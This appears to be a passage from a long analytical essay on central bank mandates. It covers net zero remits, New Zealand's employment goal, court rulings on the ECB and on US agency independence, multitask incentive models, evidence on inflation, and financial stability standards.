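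By March 2024 the Treasury had changed the instruction in its letter, although the net zero target it referred to remained. Positive Money's *Letter to Andrew Bailey* criticised the governor for attributing cuts in the Bank's climate resources to the government. The campaigners who signed it argued that climate risk is part of the Bank's financial stability work whatever the Treasury's letter contains. They also pointed out, as Ekklesia reported, that supporting net zero was still a secondary objective of the rate-setting committee.

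Net zero then remained a government goal after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. In a 2026 letter to Lord Wood of Anfield, the Bank of England wrote that the government's economic policy includes the transition to a net zero economy. But it described its own climate work in three steps that a central bank with no net zero letter could also follow. The Bank establishes whether climate change is relevant to its objectives, measures the effects where it is, and works out how to respond so that it still meets those objectives.

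### Employment and house prices in New Zealand

New Zealand's 1989 law made its Reserve Bank the model of the narrow mandate, with price stability as its only monetary policy goal. Elected governments adjusted the numerical target from the beginning. It started at 0 to 2 percent, became 0 to 3 percent after the 1996 election, and has been 1 to 3 percent since 2002.

New Zealand's Labour Party promised before the 2017 election to add an employment goal. After it took office, its finance minister, Grant Robertson, wrote the goal into his March 2018 agreement with the Reserve Bank's new governor, Adrian Orr. Parliament amended the law after committee hearings, and from April 2019 the bank had to keep prices stable and support "maximum sustainable employment". The law did not put a number on the second goal or rank it below the first, so it was much harder for outsiders to check than the inflation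 target.

During the pandemic the Reserve Bank of New Zealand cut its interest rate to 0.25 percent and bought government bonds, and house prices rose by about 30 percent in the year to mid-2021. In November 2020 the finance minister, Grant Robertson, wrote to the bank's governor, Adrian Orr, suggesting that the monetary policy remit should mention house prices. Orr advised against it and preferred to deal with housing through the bank's lending rules.

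In February 2021 Robertson issued two instructions that largely followed this advice. The first required the Reserve Bank, when regulating lenders, to take account of the government's wish for more sustainable house prices, including by dampening investors' demand for existing homes. The Reserve Bank already had a suitable tool, a limit on how much buyers could borrow against a house, and it tightened that limit for investors the same spring. The second instruction mainly required it to assess and explain how its interest rate decisions affected the government's housing policy. Its targets did not change, and it could decide for itself whether to act on the assessment.

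House prices fell by roughly a sixth from their peak in late 2021. The Reserve Bank was raising interest rates from 0.25 to 5.5 percent at the time to fight inflation, and the government had changed how it taxed landlords, so the fall is no evidence that the instructions worked.

In 2023 the National Party campaigned to restore the single goal. It won the election in October, and by the end of the year the new parliament had removed employment from the Reserve Bank's monetary objective, where it had been for less than five years. The government passed the repeal under urgency, a procedure that let it skip the committee hearings held for the original change.

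### Correction or instability

Two parties in New Zealand campaigned on changing the central bank's mandate, won, and changed it by law. The inflation target stayed at 1 to 3 percent throughout. The Reserve Bank reported repeatedly in 2022 and 2023 that its inflation and employment goals did not materially conflict, so repealing the employment goal did not force a sudden change in interest rates. This looks like democratic correction. The weak point is that parliament rushed the repeal, because legislators should hear evidence before claiming to have made a deliberate choice.

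Britain's case fits the theory less well. Ministers wrote net zero into the remit without a vote in Parliament, partly because the governor had asked for it. They changed the letter within about three years, with the same party in power and no general election in between. Pisani-Ferry and Downey want elected bodies to choose, but a finance minister's letter is a much weaker form of that choice than an act of Parliament. Still, anyone can read remit letters and see what changed, which is a great merit. Jackson, Bailey and Paterson interviewed British monetary policy experts for *Climate-related risks to central bank independence* and describe the net zero remit as a trigger for a wider debate about bringing politics back into the Bank.

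How much a reversal matters depends on the goal. Interest rates affect inflation within two or three years, so a country can try an employment goal for one parliamentary term and learn from the results. But a wind farm or a steelworks lasts for decades. If investors expect the central bank to withdraw cheap finance for such projects when the government changes, they will give the offer less weight from the start.

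DiLeo acknowledges that central bankers might reasonably conclude that it is easier to do nothing, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement in President Trump's first term and rejoined it under President Biden. But she argues that inaction is also a choice, which favours people who oppose climate policy and leaves the pace of the transition to private finance. She also thinks it impractical to wait for broad agreement in a country where large decisions often depend on one or two Senate votes. In her view, a central bank should follow the elected government of the day, even if the government's priorities shift.

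Her argument is persuasive for a central bank that is legally required to support government policy, as Britain's is, but much less so for one without that duty, such as the Fed. If the Fed followed each president's climate policy, it would be taking direction that Congress never authorised, and its officials would find it harder to refuse the president's wishes on interest rates.

### What courts require

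Where legislators have not clearly defined a central bank's role, opponents of a wider one can go to court. Lastra notes that courts can review the ECB's monetary policy decisions but not those of the Fed's policy committee. So Europe's main legal fight was over bond purchases, while the American disputes concern regulation and the dismissal of officials.

The European dispute began when German citizens filed complaints about the ECB's purchases of government bonds, which started in 2015 and eventually exceeded €2 trillion. They argued that the ECB was making economic policy, which the treaties leave to governments. In December 2018 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the programme. It looked mainly at the ECB's aim, which was to raise inflation towards 2 percent, and at its tools. It held that a monetary measure does not become economic policy merely because it has foreseeable effects on the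 economy. The court also gave the ECB broad discretion and asked only whether it had made a manifest error.

On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused, by seven votes to one, to accept that answer. It held that the ECB also had to weigh its monetary aim against the purchases' side effects, such as those on savers, house prices, public debt and weak companies kept alive by cheap credit, and that the ECB had not shown it had done so. The judges therefore found that the ECB had exceeded its powers, and that the EU court's ruling was so hard to comprehend that it did not bind Germany. They did not find that the ECB had unlawfully financed governments. Germany's Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that its purchases were proportionate.

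The Court of Justice responded three days later that it alone may rule that an EU institution has broken EU law. If each national court could decide for itself, the same ECB decision might be valid in France and void in Germany. The two courts never settled the point, but the practical dispute ended quickly. The ECB discussed proportionality at its June meeting and let the Bundesbank pass documents to the German government and parliament, and both said they were satisfied. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt to enforce the ruling further. The European Commission began legal action against Germany and dropped it after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

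People who want a narrow ECB mandate welcomed the German ruling as a limit, but the court told unelected officials to balance savers against borrowers and tenants against house owners. Defenders of narrow mandates want to keep such judgements away from these officials. In a 2020 article on the case, the legal scholar Nik de Boer and van 't Klooster called the underlying problem an authorisation gap, because the ECB has to make important choices on which the treaties give no guidance. Only a political body can authorise such a choice, even if a judge can make the ECB explain it.

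American courts ask whether Congress authorised a policy at all. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear words in a statute. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (June 2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on an old clause about the "best system of emission reduction" to push power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the clause did not clearly authorise the agency to reorganise the industry. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

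The doctrine affects the Fed as a bank regulator. If the Fed had required banks to hold extra capital against oil loans to speed up the green transition, a bank could have sued, and the Fed would have had to find clear authority for the rule in bank safety laws. A capital requirement that matched the expected losses on oil loans would have been far easier to defend.

The doctrine in effect enforces Pisani-Ferry's preference by sending large new tasks back to the legislature. Its weakness is that the Court has never defined how large a question must be for the doctrine to apply, which leaves judges a good deal of discretion. Justice Elena Kagan also argued in her dissent in the 2022 case that Congress often uses broad words on purpose so that an agency can deal with unforeseen problems.

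### The president's power to dismiss

Control over an agency's goals is weaker if someone else controls its officials. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused them of none of these, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

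The Supreme Court gave an early sign of its direction in a 2025 order that let Trump keep members of two other agencies out of office while their cases continued. Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reported that the majority distinguished the Fed as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". That September the Court also let Slaughter's dismissal stand until it could hear her case. Justice Kagan warned that the president could use this power to end the agencies' independence and partisan balance, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

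The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts gave a democratic argument that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, and voters can hold that person responsible only if he can remove the officials who carry out the laws for him. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the trade commissioners from removal, and noted that the commission now enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules and sues companies. Slaughter had proposed that judges uphold any reasonable protection that Congress chose to give. The majority replied that this test would let Congress take even the Department of Justice out of the president's control.

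Lisa Cook, the Fed governor, won a narrower victory on the same day. The government argued that no court could review a president's finding of "cause", but the majority disagreed. It held that cause must meet a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court did not fully define cause or examine the mortgage allegations. It ruled for Cook because Trump had given her no proper notice and no chance to respond. Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, dissented. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked, as quoted by Talking Points Memo.

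The Court left Trump free to try again with a fair procedure. On 9 October 2026 he set up a committee of inquiry and told Cook to attend a White House hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and an official he had appointed to lead another agency. The administration later moved the hearing to December. On 17 November Cook's lawyer said she would not take part, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Officials have threatened to proceed without her. She was still in office at that point, and no court had decided whether the allegations amount to cause.

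These rulings complicate the case for elected control because they strengthen one elected branch, the presidency, against another, Congress. Pisani-Ferry, van 't Klooster and Downey mostly have legislatures in mind, whereas the Supreme Court's majority was thinking of the president and complained that agencies free of presidential oversight often become more subservient to Congress. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can still give an executive agency ten unranked goals, but the president can dismiss any head who weighs them differently from him. Outside the Fed, a wide mandate in the United States therefore widens the president's discretion more than the agency's.

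### Aims without money

The main objection to letting politicians widen mandates is that they may do it to avoid acting themselves. Skidelsky accused the British government of this. A minister can add a sentence to a remit letter without the political risk of a carbon tax or a heat pump subsidy, which need a vote and make somebody pay. If emissions then fail to drop, the minister can blame the central bank.

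Pisani-Ferry saw a related risk for banks. A firm that borrows to invest in clean technology may be counting on the high carbon price that governments have promised. If governments break that promise, the firm may be unable to repay its loan. A central bank that encouraged such lending would then have helped cause the instability it is supposed to prevent.

Money spent through a central bank is also easy to overlook. Suppose a government asks its central bank to lend £10 billion for green projects at 2 percentage points below its normal rate. The bank gives up £200 million a year in interest, so it hands that much less profit to the Treasury. This costs taxpayers as much as a subsidy of the same size, but no legislator has voted for it.

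Defenders of elected control can answer that the problem is the secrecy, not the width of the mandate. The Treasury could pay the central bank the £200 million from its own budget, so that the subsidy would come before Parliament every year. A remit letter could also be required to state what the government is doing towards each aim with its own taxes, spending and laws. Van 't Klooster and Monnet's credit council would serve a similar purpose by comparing the ECB's lending policies with those of other public lenders, such as the European Investment Bank.

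Ministers who give a central bank a wider goal do not always leave it to pursue that goal alone. In New Zealand, a month after Finance Minister Grant Robertson gave the Reserve Bank instructions on house prices, his government announced a NZ$3.8 billion fund for housing infrastructure and higher taxes on property investors. The Reserve Bank's part was to restrain risky lending, which it could do with its existing tools.

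The reply works only if somebody enforces the extra conditions, and the minister who writes the letter has no reason to. A legislature could enforce them by blocking any new aim until it has voted on the money and the tools. That rule would have allowed New Zealand's housing instructions but held up Britain's original net zero letter, in which the minister told the Bank to support a policy without estimating what its support should achieve or cost.

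## Whether extra objectives make an agency perform worse

There is also a technical reason to make legislators vote on the tools along with each new aim. In the 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out that to hit several targets at once, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as targets, which economists call Tinbergen's rule.

Suppose inflation is 1 point too high and house prices are growing 7 points too fast. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points and house price growth by 2. If the central bank raises its rate by 2 points, it fixes inflation but leaves house prices growing 3 points too fast. If it raises the rate by 3.5 points, it fixes house prices but pushes inflation 0.75 points below target. Now give it a limit on mortgage lending that it can tighten in notches, each of which lowers house price growth by 1 point and inflation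 by 0.1. With r for the rise in the interest rate and m for the number of notches, the bank has to solve

0.5r + 0.1m = 1

2r + m = 7

and it hits both targets with a rate rise of 1 point and five notches. The second tool helps because it affects the two targets in a different proportion from the first. A tool that always lowered house price growth by four times as much as inflation would only duplicate the interest rate.

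By this rule, the Fed would have needed another tool to narrow employment gaps between groups, because it was already using its one interest rate to manage inflation and total employment. The ECB's climate factor satisfies the rule because it is a separate tool from the interest rate. The rule doesn't cover who should hold the tools. Lima, Gabriel and Lazopoulos (2021), in *Institutional Arrangements and Inflation Bias*, explain that a separate authority with its own tools works well when the two policies support each other. When the policies conflict and the two authorities coordinate badly, a single body weighing both aims may do less damage.

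### Divided effort

Tinbergen's rule assumes that officials try equally hard at everything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model what happens when people have to divide their attention. A principal sets the rewards and an agent does the work. Here the principal could be a legislature and the agent a central banker, whose rewards are mostly reappointment and reputation.

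Start with one task. The official puts in effort t, which is worth t to the public and costs the official t²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the one before. Nobody sees effort directly. The public sees a result, which is effort plus luck, and luck has a variance of σ². If the official earns α for each unit of the result, it pays to work harder until an extra unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at t = α. A stronger incentive therefore gets more work done, but it also makes the official's fortunes depend more on luck. With a risk aversion of 1, that burden is α²σ²/2, and the arrangement as a whole is worth

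α − α²/2 − α²σ²/2

This is largest when α = 1/(1 + σ²). For a task that is easy to measure, with a variance of 0.25, the best incentive is 0.8.

Suppose the official also has a second task that is just as necessary but much harder to measure, with a variance of 4. Both tasks take effort from the same working day, so the burden on the official depends only on total effort. The public gets the full value of the work if the official divides effort evenly, and nothing if the official neglects either task. If one task pays more than the other, the official will spend the whole day on it, so the two incentives have to be equal. But the official's pay then depends on luck in both results, and the best incentive falls to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 4), or about 0.19.

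| Arrangement | Incentive, clear task | Incentive, noisy task | Total effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear task only | 0.8 | none | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Both tasks, equal incentives | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19, split evenly | 0.10 |
| Both tasks, reward for the clear one only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8, all on the clear task | −0.40 |

The second row supports a narrow mandate. An official who was strictly accountable for one result is now loosely accountable for two, and does less than a quarter of the work. But the third row shows the risk of holding the official to the clear task alone. If the public needs both tasks done, rewarding only the one it can measure leads the official to neglect the other, and the result is worse than hiring nobody. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They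 show that a flat salary can be best in such cases, because most people do some work willingly and will divide it sensibly if they have no incentive to favour one task.

Splitting the job is a better solution where it is possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone else. If the two tasks in the example were each worth doing alone, two officials could work under incentives of 0.8 and 0.2. This is an argument for Tucker's separate policy committees, provided they share no members.

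The model also implies that an employer should restrict side activities most when the main job is hard to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands, because wasted hours reduce the salesperson's pay, while a bureaucrat on a fixed salary needs rules. By the same logic, a central bank that the public holds firmly to an inflation target can be allowed some research on climate or schools, but an agency whose main goal nobody can measure needs tighter limits on its other activities.

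How well the model fits central banks depends on whether their tasks compete for the same effort. A central bank can hire climate economists without taking anyone off its inflation forecasts, but it will find it harder to expand its governing board's time or the public's attention.

### Reputation and unclear missions

A model based on reputation may describe central bankers better than one based on commission, which they don't earn. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole built such a model for government agencies in 1999. In their model, officials work hard because observers judge their talent by their results, and giving them more tasks can reduce their total effort.

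Suppose talent and luck contribute equally to the variation in an official's results. Observers who see one result will credit half of any surprise to talent, so an extra unit of effort raises the official's reputation by half a unit. If the same talent affects two results, each with its own luck, an extra unit of effort on either raises the official's reputation by only a third of a unit. With three results, the gain is a quarter. Observers learn more about the official overall, but each result affects their judgment less, so the official gains less from working on it.

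Unclear missions make this worse. If observers don't know which goal an official is pursuing, a poor result on one may only mean that the official was working on another. Failure is then weak evidence about the official's talent, so officials have less motive to avoid it. Ranking the goals helps because observers then know which result to look at first. On this theory, the Fed's two unranked goals are riskier than the ECB's longer list, as long as the ECB's primary goal clearly comes first.

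Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, whose account of officials' desire for esteem Tucker borrowed, asked which tasks suit officials better than politicians. In a 2007 article in the *American Economic Review*, they concluded that officials do better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort and where it is hard to know in advance who has that ability. For tasks that redistribute income, the choice depends on how precisely the law can instruct the official. In a companion article on several tasks, they favoured politicians where a policy's losers need compensation through another policy. By these criteria, officials should estimate how floods would affect mortgage losses, while politicians, who can also pay for retraining miners, should decide how fast to close coal mines.

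### Central banks that supervise banks

Together, these theories predict that a central bank with an extra job will either control inflation less well or neglect the extra job. Economists have mostly looked for the first effect. Bank supervision is the best test case because many central banks have supervised banks for decades and many others never have.

A central bank that supervises banks may hesitate to raise interest rates because higher rates can hurt those banks. The political scientists Mark Copelovitch and David Singer tested this in 2008 with data from 23 industrial countries from 1975 to 1999. They found significantly higher inflation where the central bank also regulated banks.

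Lima and colleagues re-examined the question using data from 25 industrial countries for 1960 to 2018. Before they added controls, inflation was 2.3 points lower where a separate body was responsible for supervision. Controlling for factors such as central bank independence and openness to trade reduced the gap to about 1 point, similar to the earlier studies. When they also accounted for high inflation's tendency to persist from one year to the next, the remaining effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant effect on inflation or its volatility using their preferred method, which additionally allows each country to respond differently to worldwide shocks such as oil prices.

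The simpler comparison could mislead because separate supervisors became more common from the late 1990s, when inflation was already low almost everywhere. Average inflation in these countries fell from 13.5 percent in 1975 to around 2 percent in the 2000s. A study that does not fully account for the worldwide fall will attribute part of it to the new supervisors.

The newer result is more convincing, but it does not prove that combining the jobs is harmless. Sixteen of the 25 countries never changed their arrangements, so only the other nine provide evidence of what a change does. The method is also less precise than simpler ones and could miss a small effect.

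Extra objectives may also weaken supervision, which a study of inflation alone would miss. Lima and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Vasso Ioannidou, who found that the Fed supervised banks less strictly when it was tightening monetary policy. If the Fed was making up for the pressure that its own rate rises put on banks, it put its well-measured monetary goal ahead of its badly measured supervisory one, as the third row of the table would suggest.

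### Inflation-only and employment mandates

The strongest evidence against narrow mandates comes from banking crises. Hansen (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, compared up to 142 countries from 1970 to 2012, excluding the most authoritarian. He expected independent central banks to respond too timidly to a crisis because they worry about their reputation for fighting inflation. In his data, unemployment rose on average roughly three times as much during a banking crisis in countries with above-average central bank independence as in the rest. Share prices and credit also fell further.

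The usual measures of independence complicate this finding because they count an inflation-only mandate as part of independence. Hansen therefore measured independence and mandates separately. He called a bank functionally independent if the law protected its governor from dismissal, kept the government from voting on policy, and limited lending to the government. He scored mandates from 1, where price stability is the only goal, to 6, where the law lists other economic goals and leaves out price stability.

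Among countries with functionally independent central banks, those whose banks had inflation-only mandates had the worst crises, with the largest rises in unemployment and the largest falls in credit. Banks with more weight on employment or growth cut real interest rates further, which suggests that the difference came at least partly from monetary policy. Hansen also mentions interviews in which South African central bankers said their mandate had discouraged them from lending to save a large bank.

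Central banks with wider mandates did not have higher inflation, as long as they were independent in other respects. When functional independence was low, each step up the scale was associated with inflation about a tenth higher. The estimate for banks with high functional independence was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Hansen thinks central bankers have learned to value low inflation so much that they no longer need a law to make them pursue it.

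That would help to solve Robert Hall's puzzle about the low inflation of the early 1990s. But Hansen's data end in 2012, during a long period of low inflation, so they can't show how employment mandates perform when inflation is hard to control. Countries also choose their mandates, and those that give independent banks wide mandates may differ in ways his controls miss. The euro area is a particular worry, because its members share a central bank and suffered badly after 2008 for many reasons. His results on independence held when he excluded Western Europe and North America, which is somewhat reassuring.

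Employment differs from most of the goals that people now want to add. Governments measure it every month, and the interest rate affects it directly. The same policy also often suits both employment and inflation, because a recession usually lowers both. Hansen's findings therefore support adding a second goal that outsiders can check and that the existing tool can serve. They do not support adding climate or wealth inequality, which the interest rate affects only weakly or in conflicting ways.

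### Climate work and public trust

Nobody has a good estimate of how climate work affects a central bank's control of inflation, because the work is recent and small in scale. Researchers have instead studied how it affects trust in the bank. Trust matters because people who trust the bank tend to expect inflation to return to target, which makes the target easier to reach.

The German public appears to approve of the ECB's climate activities. Eickmeier and Petersen (2024) surveyed 4,151 German households in June 2023 for *The ECB's Climate Activities and Public Trust*. They told all respondents that the ECB was managing climate risks and would support the move to a green economy, then asked how this affected their trust in the ECB. About 61 percent said it strengthened their trust somewhat and 8 percent said greatly. About 21 percent said it weakened their trust somewhat and 9 percent said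 greatly.

The survey did not offer "no change" as an answer, so people without strong feelings had to choose a side, and some may have chosen "strengthens somewhat" to be polite. A Hungarian survey that did offer a neutral answer suggests how much this matters. Economania's *What does the general public think about central banks going green?* (2024) describes interviews with 1,000 adults in spring 2023, when Hungarian inflation was 24 to 25 percent. Asked how green measures would affect their trust in the central bank, 56 percent said not at all, 37 percent said it would rise and 6 percent said it would fall. Hungary's central bank has environmental sustainability in its mandate, which may make green measures seem more natural there.

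Of all the German households surveyed, 23 percent thought that climate work helped the ECB do its main job, while 17 percent feared for price stability and 20 percent for the bank's independence. The public is therefore divided over much the same question as the experts. Trust rose most among people who already trusted the ECB or worried about climate change. An institution that pleases mainly its supporters and annoys its critics may become more controversial even if average trust rises.

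Experiments are better evidence than people's descriptions of their own reactions. Ehrmann, Georgarakos and Kenny (2023), in *Credibility Gains from Communicating with the Public*, ran one in September 2021 within the ECB's regular survey of more than 10,000 consumers in six euro area countries. They randomly divided respondents into five groups. One read nothing, and the others read different parts of the ECB's new strategy. Everyone then estimated the chance that the ECB would keep prices stable over the next three years.

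| What people read | Effect on the estimated chance of stable prices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | average estimate of 43% |
| The 2 percent target | about 2 points higher |
| The target and why it helps the economy | almost 5 points higher |
| The target and the ECB's climate plans | about 2 points higher |
| The target and plans to count housing costs | about 2 points higher |

Reading about climate did not change confidence beyond the effect of the target alone. Critics of mission creep would expect it to lower confidence, while the German survey might suggest that it would raise it. An average effect of zero could still hide gains among some people and losses among others. Explaining monetary policy raised confidence most, and part of that effect lasted even as inflation rose. Dräger and Nghiem (2023), in *Inflation Literacy, Inflation Expectations, and Trust in the Central Bank*, also found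 in a randomised trial in Germany that explaining inflation and monetary policy raised trust.

More than half of the consumers in the ECB's survey had heard nothing about the bank in the two months after it announced its new strategy, and only about 30 percent of the German households already knew of its climate activities. A central bank is unlikely to gain or lose much public trust through work that most people have not noticed. Politicians do notice, and they can change its mandate or choose its next governor, but none of these studies covers them.

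### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Warsh made the boldest claim about performance when he linked the Fed's wider ambitions to the worst inflation in four decades. He said in his lecture that institutional drift "has coincided with" the Fed's failure to keep prices stable, which is true but shows only timing. He also made the stronger claim that "forays far afield" led to systematic errors in economic policy.

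His own list of the errors behind the inflation includes neither climate nor inclusion. He says the Fed came to believe that price stability would largely take care of itself, trusted its models too much, ignored money, and blamed the pandemic and Vladimir Putin for inflation that government spending and money creation had caused. These are all mistakes about a central bank's core job. An institution with no other interests could have made them, and the lecture does not show that the Fed's other interests caused them.

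Jon Hilsenrath, who covered the Fed for the Wall Street Journal, did not blame mission creep for what he called the Fed's serious error of judgement. In *Squaring the accounts of Kevin Warsh* (2025), he wrote that the Fed made no interest rate decision with climate change in mind, and pointed to the transcripts of its meetings. The transcripts he cited could not include those for 2021, because the Fed publishes them about five years late. He argued that the Fed had prepared for a collapse in demand like that of 2008 but faced a shock to global supply chains.

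Researchers mostly attribute the inflation to causes other than central bankers' side interests. Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chairman, and the economist Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that most of the early surge in American inflation came from energy, food and shortages of particular goods, and that the tight labour market mattered little at first and more later. Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed estimated in 2022 that supply problems explained about half of the excess inflation and strong demand about a third. Other economists at the same bank thought that government support had added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. This supports Warsh's argument about spending, though Congress approved that spending.

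The Fed was also late, first raising rates in March 2022, when consumer prices were almost 8 percent higher than a year before. Its 2020 framework was partly responsible for the delay, as Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, argued in a 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution. The Fed had promised to make up for years of low inflation by letting it run moderately above 2 percent for a time, and to hold rates near zero until the economy reached maximum employment. In its 2025 review the Fed returned to a symmetric 2 percent target, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *The Federal Reserve’s Monetary Policy Framework* notes.

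But most of that framework dealt with inflation and total employment, the two goals Congress had set. Only the word "inclusive" fits Warsh's complaint about social aims. If that word had determined policy, the Fed would presumably have waited for unemployment to fall further among the groups that were worst off. When it raised rates, the latest figures showed unemployment of 6.6 percent among Black workers, twice the rate for white workers and well above its 2019 low. The wording may have encouraged the Fed to wait in 2021, but the Fed still raised rates in 2022.

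Official statistics and central banks' own announcements show no pattern of banks with narrower mandates acting sooner or having less inflation. That pattern should have appeared if wider goals had distracted the other banks.

| Economy | Central bank's goals at the time | First rate rise | Peak inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Stable prices and employment, unranked | October 2021 | 7.3% |
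| Britain | Stable prices first, then government policy, including net zero | December 2021 | 11.1% |
| United States | Employment, stable prices and moderate long-term rates, unranked | March 2022 | 9.1% |
| Sweden | Stable prices | April 2022 | 10.2% |
| Switzerland | Stable prices, with regard for the economy | June 2022 | 3.5% |
| Euro area | Stable prices first, then EU policies | July 2022 | 10.6% |

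New Zealand's central bank had the employment goal that critics later repealed, and it was the first to raise rates. Sweden's had one of the narrowest mandates, yet in February 2022 it still expected to leave its rate unchanged until the second half of 2024. Switzerland had the lowest peak inflation, but it also had a strong currency and was less exposed to the jump in European gas prices. Six economies are too few to measure the effect of a mandate, and peak inflation depends heavily on energy prices. In the euro area, for example, annual inflation in August 2022 was 6.6 percent in France and 25.2 percent in Estonia, although both had the same central bank, with the same mandate and climate policy.

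Warsh's idea of drift also covers emergency tools, and there he has a better case. The Fed was still adding to its bond holdings in early March 2022, including mortgage bonds during a housing boom. It had said it would finish buying before it raised rates, so the slow end of a crisis programme delayed its response to inflation. The ECB had also planned to stop buying first. It ended net purchases at the start of July 2022 and raised rates three weeks later, when inflation was already above 8 percent.

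## Whether stability can be a monitorable objective

Outsiders find it harder to judge officials on financial stability than on inflation, partly because some of the data is confidential. The rarity of crises is a harder problem, and even a legislator who could read all the data would face it.

### What a quiet decade proves

Suppose careful supervision keeps the chance of a banking crisis at 2 percent a year, while careless supervision lets it rise to 5 percent. These figures are plausible given that the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, estimated in 2010 that a country has a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average. If each year's risk is independent, a decade without a crisis is more likely than not either way, with a probability of about 82 percent (0.98¹⁰) under careful supervision and about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) under careless supervision.

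The last column of the table shows what a legislator should conclude after starting with no idea which kind of supervisor the country has.

| Years without a crisis | Chance if supervision is careful | Chance if it is careless | Chance that supervision is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 54% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 58% |
| 25 | 60% | 28% | 69% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% | 83% |

A legislator would need to see about 95 years without a crisis to be 95 percent sure that supervision was careful. A crisis is not conclusive either. Careful supervisors have an 18 percent chance of at least one crisis in a decade and careless ones have a 40 percent chance, so a legislator who sees a crisis should still put the chance that supervision was careful at 31 percent. Real crises also depend on what came before. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long calm encourages people to borrow too much, in which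 case a quiet decade may even be a bad sign.

This is a problem for Tucker's view that the desire for esteem keeps officials committed to their task. A careless supervisor has a 77 percent chance of finishing a five-year term without a crisis. Borrowers notice that a strict supervisor makes loans slightly more expensive every year, but nobody sees the crises it prevents. Legislators therefore need something they can check before a crisis happens.

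### Resilience standards

Tucker's answer is a standard of resilience. Politicians would decide how much stress the financial system should be able to withstand, and officials would work out what that requires of banks. Suppose the law says severe crises should occur no more than once a century on average, and officials use a model to estimate the yearly risk at 3 percent when banks have a loss-absorbing capital ratio of 10 percent, 1.5 percent at a ratio of 12 percent, and 1 percent at a ratio of 14 percent. The law would then require a ratio of 14 percent.

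A legislator can check that banks meet the ratio and that the ratio follows from the model, but can't easily check the model. If officials revise the model so that a ratio of 13 is enough, the requirement falls without a change in the law.

Britain recently lowered its benchmark without any such limit in law. In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England's committee for system-wide risks, cut its estimate of the appropriate level of Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, from about 14 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets to about 13 percent. The Bank's governor, Bailey (2025), explained in a letter to the finance minister that some banks had become less important to the system and that measurement of risk had improved. The committee had weighed more expensive borrowing in normal times against the damage that crises do to growth. These may be good reasons,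 but Parliament had no standard of its own for judging them.

Banks can game a capital ratio too, because it depends on how risky their assets are judged to be. A bank with £100 billion of loans and an average risk weight of 50 percent needs £6.5 billion of capital to reach 13 percent. If it persuades its supervisor to accept a model that lowers the average weight to 40 percent, it needs only £5.2 billion for the same loans. Tucker's paper *Is the financial system sufficiently resilient* (2019) proposes that agencies publish an annual staff report on where they have quietly tightened or loosened policy. These reports would reveal such changes, provided the staff could write candidly about their superiors.

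People also disagree about what resilience is. The New Economics Foundation's *How resilient is the UK's financial system?* (2024) presents an index that ranks Britain's financial system as the least resilient in the G7. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) describes British banks as well capitalised and able to support the economy through much worse conditions. Both can be right, because the index compares the structure of whole financial systems, while the Bank is judging how much loss British banks could absorb.

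A standard is easier to check when it covers a single service. The FPC has set limits on how long the financial system may take to restore critical payments after a severe cyber attack or technical failure. Anyone can time an outage, and firms can rehearse for one. NCAER's opinion piece *How 'resilience' became global finance's mirage of strength* contrasts cybersecurity, which sets recovery times for defined threats, with finance, where authorities demand resilience to every shock. The authorities could set more recovery times for defined threats, but a payment system can work perfectly during an excessive lending boom.

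### GDP-at-Risk

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz suggested, in Money and Banking, that the law could state the goal using a measure like GDP-at-Risk. This is the growth rate that the economy has only a small chance, usually 5 percent, of falling below. If forecasters expect growth of 2 percent next year but see a 5 percent chance that output will shrink by 3 percent or more, GDP-at-Risk is −3 percent. Forecasters estimate it from past data on how credit, asset prices and other financial conditions affected the worst outcomes. A law could require an agency to keep GDP-at-Risk above −3 percent.

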